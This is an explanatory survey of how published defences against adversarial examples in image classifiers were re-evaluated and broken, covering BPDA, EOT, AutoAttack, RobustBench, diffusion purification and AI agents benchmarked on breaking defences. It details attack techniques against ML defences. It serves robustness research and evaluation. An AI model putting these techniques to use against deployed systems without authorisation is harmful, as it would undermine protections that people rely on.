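The accuracy that a defence's designers report under attack is only an upper bound, so other researchers can test it by attacking the defence under the same threat model with attacks the designers didn't try. If accuracy falls, the reported figure was too high, even if the idea behind the defence is good.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues attacked every defence at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof, nine papers in all. They kept each attack within the perturbation budget the defence's designers had chosen. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, they attacked the full test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they attacked 1,000 random images and counted an attack as a success only if it produced a specific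 wrong label picked at random beforehand, which is harder to achieve.

| Defence | Data | Budget | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2, scaled by image size) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
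| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2, scaled by image size) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider six of them completely broken and Defense-GAN partly broken. Some designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table shows results for the defence alone.

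Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wrote a special attack for such inputs and reported 50% accuracy under it for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% result, then attacked the same model with BPDA, which replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The model had trained against the designers' weaker attack and learned little resistance to other attacks.

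The designers' own results suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. It left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker who has the whole model should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

One defence resizes each ImageNet image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it to 331 at a random position, which allows 12,528 different patterns. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed group of these patterns, and called an attack on a much larger group "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a random sample of patterns at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

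PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean the image. The paper likewise dismissed attacks on the whole defence, because gradients vanish on the way through that model, and reported 46% accuracy. BPDA, which skips the cleaning step when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 9%. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested only against a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at every step broke it.

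Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy under attack is harder to interpret. The defence replaces an image with a similar one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, so they would still be misclassified. The real version's imprecise search for a replacement disturbs them, and the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining accuracy therefore comes from a flaw in the search rather than from the principle behind the defence.

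The claims for the two defences without obfuscated gradients held up. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% for adversarial training, and the new attacks left it at 47%. The designers of cascade adversarial training had claimed only 16%, after testing with C&W, and Athalye and colleagues could not materially reduce that figure. Cascade adversarial training is a weak defence, since ordinary adversarial training reaches over 70% at the same budget, but its designers had measured it properly.

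Only four of the nine teams had released complete code, so Athalye and colleagues worked partly from their own reimplementations. For PixelDefend, they also used a newer generative model than the original. These differences could change a result by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 46% to 9%.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether these evaluations were accurate.

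*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) attacks thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Where two defences rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, it includes only one. It reports the results for all thirteen rather than picking out the most striking cases afterwards. According to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, only three of the thirteen original papers lacked an adaptive attack.

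Tramèr and colleagues found a stronger attack on each of the thirteen defences. They contacted all the designers before publishing, and twelve teams confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate, while the other did not respond. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
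| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, classifier with detectors | 30% accuracy | 11% |
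| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% accuracy | 37% |

Mixup inference, a defence that blends each input with other images before classifying it, shows why a model's score without the defence matters. The underlying model had already been through a form of adversarial training and scored 42.5% without the blending, so almost all of the apparent gain of about 15 points was a measurement error.

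**k-Winners-Take-All** keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss jump as the input changes. Its designers ran many attacks, but for only 20 to 40 steps and without restarts. Two of the attacks, including C&W, were designed to find small L2 changes, although the claim concerned L∞. The main black-box test used adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks of that kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a robustness claim of 50% or less.

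The new evaluation began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the loss around a single image showed the cause, which was several flat stretches and jumps within a 0.1% change to the input. Averaging gradients over many nearby points got the attack past the jumps. This attack also cut the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from a claimed 13.1% to 0%.

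**The Odds are Odd.** This detector adds s₁, which is large when noise often changes the model's answer, to s₂, the model's lead for its chosen class without noise. Some invented numbers show why standard attacks give themselves away:

| Input | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise | s₁ + s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD example | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| C&W example | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
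| PGD with EOT | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Example that copies an ordinary image's logits | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A threshold of 3 would catch the C&W example and both PGD examples, which are far too confident. It would miss the example with copied logits, because the detector uses only logits.

The final attack combined logit copying with EOT, and the detector rejected the resulting adversarial images less often than it rejected ordinary ones. Hosseini and colleagues independently published a very similar attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that logit copying would work less well against an adversarially trained classifier, so a detector built on one would need a separate evaluation.

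A defence based on error-correcting codes assigns each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output. An attacker who flips one or two digits should not be able to change the answer.

The designers reported 57% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give identical images the same label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. The designers treated the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

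Tramèr and colleagues suspected the unstable log(exp(y)) step described earlier. The code converted each network's output to a number between 0 and 1, took the logarithm, and passed the result to a softmax, which exponentiates its inputs. Computing the attack's loss then required another logarithm.

Removing the conversion and the logarithm and switching to the margin loss brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack also targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, started each attempt from five random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if PGD later moved off it.

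Some failures had nothing to do with unusual gradients. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and nothing in its design should hinder PGD. But its designers ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three restarts reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack then succeeded on the remaining images. It starts from a badly distorted image that the model gets wrong and moves back towards the original.

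Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks. The defence uses one detector per class to check the classifier's answer. Its designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. This wasted part of the attack's budget, because only the detector for the label the classifier had chosen could let the input through. Targeting one wrong class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only one more point, which suggests that 11% is close to the defence's true robustness but doesn't prove it.

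Carlini, one of the researchers on this study, concluded that the thirteen defences had failed in essentially the same way as those of 2018, by making gradient descent difficult, even though their designers had often argued at length that the defences didn't do this. That explanation fits k-Winners-Take-All and the error-correcting codes better than it fits ensemble diversity or asymmetrical adversarial training, where the designers used a weak attack. Carlini also blames the way conferences work. Each conference received between fifty and a hundred papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers with the expertise to check them. Designers who break their own defence after six months of work usually have nothing left to publish.

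### Sabre and single lines of code

A small coding error can undermine an evaluation, just as a poorly chosen attack can. In 2024, a repeat evaluation of a defence called Sabre found clear signs of gradient masking and traced them to a bug in the original evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

Sabre's designers responded by changing the defence and adding a component that their paper hadn't described. The new version contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline. They changed the defence again, but disabling a single line while running the attack brought robust accuracy back to 0%.

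No stage required a new attack technique, only access to the code. A reader could not have found the first bug from the paper alone, and the component added later wasn't in the paper.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purification defence, adds noise to the input and then removes it step by step. A variant called GDMP also steers each denoising step towards the original input to preserve its content.

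Designers of earlier purification defences mostly tested them with BPDA. DiffPure's designers went further and estimated the full gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim questioned this method because its result depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. In *DiffAttack* (2023), Kang, Song and Li reported that AutoAttack also failed on these defences, and attributed this to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

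Later evaluators computed exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *ADBM* (2024) both combined PGD and EOT with checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others. *ADBM* increased the number of steps and random draws until further increases no longer strengthened the attack, then ran the whole attack three times on 512 images. The researchers considered the heavy computation worthwhile to avoid a false sense of security.

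Randomness also raises the question of what counts as a successful attack. Most evaluators had purified the finished adversarial example once and checked the answer. In *DiffHammer* (NeurIPS 2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues purified it ten times and reported both the average accuracy over the ten runs and the share of images classified correctly in all ten. The second figure matters when an attacker needs only one success, as when someone repeatedly tries to log in to another person's account.

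This stricter standard lowers measured accuracy even without an attacker. DiffPure classified only 76.56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly in all ten runs, although its average accuracy was 90.98%. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, its average accuracy fell to 42.54% and its ten-run accuracy to 22.66%. For GDMP, the corresponding figures under attack were 41.64% and 27.54%. Repeated tries alone therefore account for more than 14 points of the gap between DiffPure's average clean accuracy and its ten-run accuracy under attack.

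Wang and colleagues also argue that EOT can mislead an attack on purification. If the classifier is easiest to fool by changing an image in one direction after some random draws and in the opposite direction after others, the average gradient may help with neither. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives those more weight. It lowered DiffPure's average accuracy about 10 points further than PGD with EOT did.

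In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025, revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu then found faults in the earlier repeat attacks. Some software rounded the diffusion time steps differently in the forward and backward passes, so the attacker computed gradients for slightly different steps from those the defence had taken. Other attacks used too few random draws. None computed gradients through the steering that GDMP uses. Wang and colleagues' own code used an approximation to the gradient, and used it incorrectly.

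Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, from the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues had measured, even though they kept the old single-purification test and ran only ten attack steps. They then adopted the ten-run test and added a majority vote, in which the defence purifies the input ten times and returns the most common label. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and the same type of classifier.

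| Measurement | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in all ten runs, PGD with EOT (Wang and colleagues) | 31.05% | 36.91% |
| Correct in all ten runs, selective attack (Wang and colleagues) | 22.66% | 27.54% |
| Correct in all ten runs, AutoAttack with corrected gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Majority vote of ten runs, AutoAttack with corrected gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | 39.45% | 16.8% |

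Kassis and colleagues' own comparison table gives the two PGD figures the other way round, so the numbers here follow *DiffHammer*.

The two teams disagree about whether a purification defence needs a special attack. Kassis and colleagues say that ordinary attacks work best once the gradients are right, because they push the diffusion model into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. They reran Wang and colleagues' selective attack with corrected gradients. On GDMP with a majority vote, it was clearly worse than the ordinary attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy against 16.8%. On DiffPure in the ten-run test, it was better, leaving 10.16% against 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute that difference to random variation, but it amounts to 18 of their 256 test images, which is a large difference to be chance. The evidence for correcting the gradients is stronger than the evidence for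 abandoning the selective attack.

The largest correction in *DiffBreak* concerns MimicDiffusion, a defence that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The attacker's gradient can therefore reach the input only through this guidance. Computing that gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. MimicDiffusion's designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73%.

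Those two numbers are not directly comparable, because the lower one counts an image as broken if any of 128 purified copies gets a wrong label. Even if each copy had only a 1% chance of failing, 72% of images would fail at least once in 128 tries. Majority-vote accuracy, which was 25.78%, is a better guide. When the vote was wrong, at most half of the copies can have had the right label, so average accuracy over single purifications was at most about 63%, still some 30 points below the claim.

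Kassis and colleagues developed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It cut the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to between 0% and 3.13%, even with a majority vote. The attack limits changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of an L∞ budget, so it shows that the defences are weak against another threat but does not refute their designers' L∞ claims.

Purification didn't reliably help models that were already robust. Wang and colleagues put three purification methods in front of two adversarially trained classifiers, whose robust accuracies were 60.0% and 53.1%. Under the strongest attack on each, none of the six combinations had a higher average accuracy than the classifier alone. With PGD alone, one combination would have looked like an improvement, with 69.37% accuracy compared with the classifier's 60.0%, but their selective attack reduced it to 56.48%.

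### How far a successful repeat attack reaches

Anyone with the model can easily check an adversarial example within the budget by submitting it and seeing the output. A repeat attack that finds enough of these examples refutes the accuracy claim. Designers generally accept this, as the replies from twelve of the thirteen teams in 2020 show.

The number of broken defences is weaker evidence about defences in general. Athalye and colleagues covered every paper of one kind at one conference, so seven out of nine applies only to that group. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen for variety, so thirteen out of thirteen isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail. Both groups consist of accepted papers, and Carlini complains that conferences tend to reject defences with modest claims and restricted threat models. If so, accepted defences may be more likely to fail than others.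 Researchers who fail to break a defence may also be less likely to publish, which would leave sound defences out of the record.

Breaking a defence doesn't refute the idea behind it, and Tramèr and colleagues say some of the techniques they attacked may have merit. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and then classifies it. Without adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 35% to 15% under their attack. But when they attacked the classifier without the deletion and reconstruction, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. Training on reconstructed images seems to have made the classifier somewhat robust, as ME-Net's designers had hoped.

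Another of the thirteen, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, may have been weakened by its implementation. This detector counts the gradient steps needed to change the model's answer, to estimate how far the input is from another class. The usual L∞ version of PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size. The designers did not take the sign, which they said was intentional, so the step size depended on the size of the gradient. The gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the model is confident than when it is undecided, which made the count a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with none of the attacks detected, but they think it would probably have worked better with the sign included. A corrected version would need to be tested with a new adaptive attack, since both of Sabre's revisions failed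 as completely as the original.

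## Standard attack suites and automated attackers

Repeat attacks like these take an expert days or weeks for each defence, and two experts may run attacks of different strength, which makes their results hard to compare. A standard attack suite instead runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model. The best known is AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020). *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool for measuring robustness.

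Croce and Hein noticed that even teams who tried to follow published advice on evaluation overestimated how robust their defences were. They blamed PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and reliance on a single type of attack.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** makes one run of 100 steps and accepts any wrong answer.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted loss** makes nine runs of 100 steps. Each run aims at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, using a version of the difference-of-logits-ratio loss.
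- **FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and repeats. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps, and its result counts only if the change is within the perturbation budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the model's scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

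Attacks that target one wrong class at a time are often much stronger than attacks that accept any error. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the targeted version of the second attack reduced robust accuracy to 35.93%, while the untargeted version reduced it to 48.41%.

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. It then checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of these is true:

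- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. With a budget of 8/255, for instance, the first steps have size 16/255. If 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the size stays the same, but if only 16 do, it drops to 8/255. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which stops the attack from changing direction too abruptly.

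The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a 1,000-step run has its first checkpoint after step 220. In longer runs, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. With fixed-step PGD, the loss tends to level off after a few steps however long the run is, so a large number of steps is weak evidence of a strong attack.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lowered average robust accuracy only slightly more than the best fixed setting did, to 54.00% compared with 54.84%. The main benefit is that the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which setting will work. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD lost had masked gradients, and very large steps worked best on them.

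### Why AutoAttack takes the worst case for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein's results for a k-Winners-Take-All model, which classified 79.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, show why this matters:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted loss | 32.34% |
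| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, worst case for each image | 18.50% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was by far the strongest attack, and FAB did not break a single image. The other attacks still broke 194 of the 2,044 test images that survived Square Attack. On another model the order was reversed. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, while the targeted version left 0%. An evaluator who had picked one attack beforehand could have overestimated robust accuracy by almost 90 percentage points.

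AutoAttack uses the same settings for every dataset, model and distance measure, so a defence's designer can't weaken the attack by choosing a poor step size, whether by accident or because the result looked good. Fixed settings also make scores from different teams comparable. The disadvantage is that the suite isn't tailored to how a particular defence works.

The targeted version of the difference-of-logits-ratio loss needs at least four classes, so, like the original, it doesn't work on a signature verifier that only accepts or rejects.

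### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers published at leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The original evaluation of the remaining model used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image, and gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%, which was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

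For randomised defences, Croce and Hein modified AutoAttack by using EOT with 20 draws at each Auto-PGD step. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. The modified suite lowered all nine reported robust accuracy figures for these defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The test also changed the ranking of defences. One model's robust accuracy dropped from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, below the 44.04% that AutoAttack measured for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. These results cover defences published by early 2020, and designers have since been able to use AutoAttack while developing their own.

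### What RobustBench shows

AutoAttack became the basis of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard organised by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. They accept only defences that generally have nonzero gradients, contain no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when they classify an input. These rules roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient, and they also exclude diffusion purification. The organisers make an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

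In April 2026, the best entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual ones for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which studies how robustness grows with model size and the amount of training data. The model of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, was 42.66%.

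A 30-point difference between two models tested with the same attacks, images and budget is good evidence of real progress. Comparing the figures in the two original papers would be much less reliable. The suite also sets a minimum standard, since every entry has been tested against at least these four attacks.

RobustBench also lists the best known robust accuracy, which takes account of stronger attacks that other researchers have run. For 95 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, this was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's figure. For most entries the two numbers are identical, which may just mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack, so the agreement may not be strong support for AutoAttack.

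The four larger differences involve defences that add something unusual to the network. Three of them, along with one on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, start from a model that is listed separately, so the effect of the addition can be read off directly:

| Addition | Data | Model without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
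| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network. Every row shows a gain in robustness under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under the stronger attack. The stronger attacks were simple. MeanSparse was tested with Auto-PGD and BPDA, and the neural ODE block with AutoAttack plus adversarial examples made for the original model. The results remove the evidence that the additions helped. They don't prove that the additions did harm, because the models without them may not have been attacked as carefully.

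With AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse (first row) would have ranked first on the leaderboard for both datasets. RobustBench has a column that warns when an AutoAttack result may be unreliable, but the MeanSparse entries carry no warning.

### How defences become tuned to a benchmark

A defence can exploit a benchmark's blind spots even if its designers don't intend it to. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack overestimates the accuracy of each by 0 to 5 points. If the team publishes the variant with the highest score, it will probably publish one of the largest overestimates. The same thing happens across a field when conferences prefer the defences with the best scores.

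Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. They regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and the original AutoAttack paper recommends the suite only as a minimal test for new defences.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

After breaking thirteen defences in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it and no single strategy would have broken them all. Croce and colleagues reply that adaptive attacks are slow and have no common standard, and that a fixed suite of attacks measures robustness accurately in most cases if the benchmark restricts which defences it accepts.

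Neither side claims that passing AutoAttack proves a defence robust. They disagree about how much of the remaining evaluation needs a person, and researchers have since tested this in several ways.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, observed that people build adaptive attacks mostly from reusable parts. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches through combinations of three kinds of part:

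- attack algorithms and their settings, from FGM to Auto-PGD and Square Attack;
- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient using BPDA;
- loss functions, including one that copies the logits of an ordinary image, as Tramèr and colleagues did against *The Odds are Odd*.

The tool first tries every possible change to the network, using one standard attack. It then tests candidate attacks on a small sample of images, discards the weakest three-quarters, and repeats the process with the remaining candidates on more images. Once it has chosen an attack, it searches for a second one that works on the images the first failed to break, and so on. It uses the altered network only to create adversarial examples, and checks them on the original.

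Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. On 10 of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. The search included outdated attacks, and against one defence with a detector, a weak attack worked well because it was too weak to trigger the detector.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice of attacks in a fixed suite. Their method starts with an empty suite and keeps adding whichever attack breaks the most additional images per step of computation. They built two suites, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 of the top defences on RobustBench. In 29 cases the result was lower than the best known robust accuracy, so even where AutoAttack's figure and the best known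 figure agreed, both were often still too high. The suite's success rate is guaranteed to be at least 63% of the best achievable with the attacks in the original pool, but only on the model used to build it. Liu and colleagues, too, recommend their suites only as a minimal test.

Both projects show that software can do much of the trial and error. But people had invented all the parts, and Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that full automation could not find truly new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that simple algorithms break image defences far better than people working by hand, but that the strongest approach against most defences was for a person to write an attack program and then run it. On this evidence, Tramèr and colleagues were right that a fixed suite is not enough, but they underestimated how much of the tuning a computer could do.

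### When an attack succeeds and the defence still answers correctly

Dummy-class defences defeat standard attack suites, and giving the attacks more computing power does not fix this. For a problem with K classes, the network has 2K outputs, one for each real class and one for its dummy partner. During training, the network learns to put adversarial examples made from cat pictures into the "dummy cat" class. When the trained network chooses "dummy cat", the system reports "cat".

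AutoAttack looks for an input on which some other output's logit exceeds the correct class's, so it treats "dummy cat" as a wrong answer. The invented numbers below are for a network with two real classes, cat and dog, given a picture of a cat. The dummy dog's logit is always too low to matter.

| Input | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Margin that AutoAttack uses | Margin that decides the answer | Final answer |
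|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Cat |
| Change A | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 | Cat |
| Change B | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 | Dog |

The first margin compares "cat" with every other output. The second compares the higher of the two cat outputs with the rest, because either one leads to the answer "cat". Both changes make the first margin negative, so both look like successes. Change A looks better, at −3 compared with −1 for change B, but it leaves the final answer correct and moves the picture further from an error. An attack that minimises the first margin will therefore choose A and miss B, the only change that fools the system.

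An evaluator who then checks the final answers will wrongly count this picture as robust, while one who relies on the attack's own success count would record an error that never happened.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that pushes down both outputs of the correct pair at once and puts more weight on whichever is higher. The weight on the real class is

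α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_dummy))),

and the dummy class gets 1 − α. With c = 2, close to the value that worked best in one of their tests, an attack that had reached change A would put 99.8% of the weight on lowering the dummy cat. At change B, the split would be 73% to 27%.

They tested three dummy-class defences on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% on the first, from 57.18% to 31.32% on the second, and from 50.18% to 39.83% on the third. The drops on CIFAR-100 were between 10 and 15 points. On the first defence, their attack brought robust accuracy below AutoAttack's final result within three steps.

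A simpler correction would be to merge each pair into one output, the higher of the two, before running AutoAttack. This would correct the margin, but the gradient would act on only one member of the pair at a time, and lowering one can let the other rise. Yu and colleagues found that a version of their attack that switched abruptly between the two was weaker than one that lowered both.

They also claim that these defences were designed to exploit weaknesses in standard evaluations. Their experiments show that the defences benefit from such a weakness, but not that anyone intended this. The designers said they aimed to reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary images that adversarial training usually causes.

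The same mismatch can affect a signature verifier. Suppose a network gives each signature a probability of being genuine, and a bank accepts only those above a decision threshold of 0.9. A standard attack for classifiers counts a forgery as successful once its probability passes 0.5, which makes the verifier look weaker than it is, since the bank would still reject the forgery at 0.6. A false-rejection attack that lowers a genuine signature from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as a failure, which makes the verifier look stronger than it is, since the bank would now reject the signature.

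### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code and react to the results) might do the work that search tools leave to people. It can read a defence's code, work out why a standard attack fails, and write a new attack.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint archive over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 cleaner implementations from a Google self-study course.

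The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. Scoring needs no judgement, because the evaluators run the defence on the altered images and count it as broken if its accuracy is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

Whether a defence counts as broken under this definition doesn't show whether its published claim is true. If a defence has 90% ordinary accuracy and a claimed robust accuracy of 60%, an agent that reduces its robust accuracy to 46% disproves the claim, but the defence doesn't count as broken. If the claimed robust accuracy is only 30%, an attack that confirms that figure exactly counts as a break. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also warn that a successful attack on their copy of a defence doesn't conclusively refute the original, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

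The final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, appeared in July 2025. It gives these results:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Scores on teaching exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can attack research code.

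An earlier experiment split the job into four stages and shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run as a single function from image to answer. It made 22 of those usefully differentiable, got a one-step attack to work on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in version 1 of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't contain. Other failures came from obfuscated gradients, the problem that most often requires an expert. The agent would follow a gradient that led nowhere and never find the cause.

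The benchmark includes defences that published attacks have already broken, so a model may have seen those attacks during training. This seems to have mattered little in the 2025 tests, because giving the agent the published attack didn't noticeably improve its success rate. It could matter more for a model that makes better use of published attacks.

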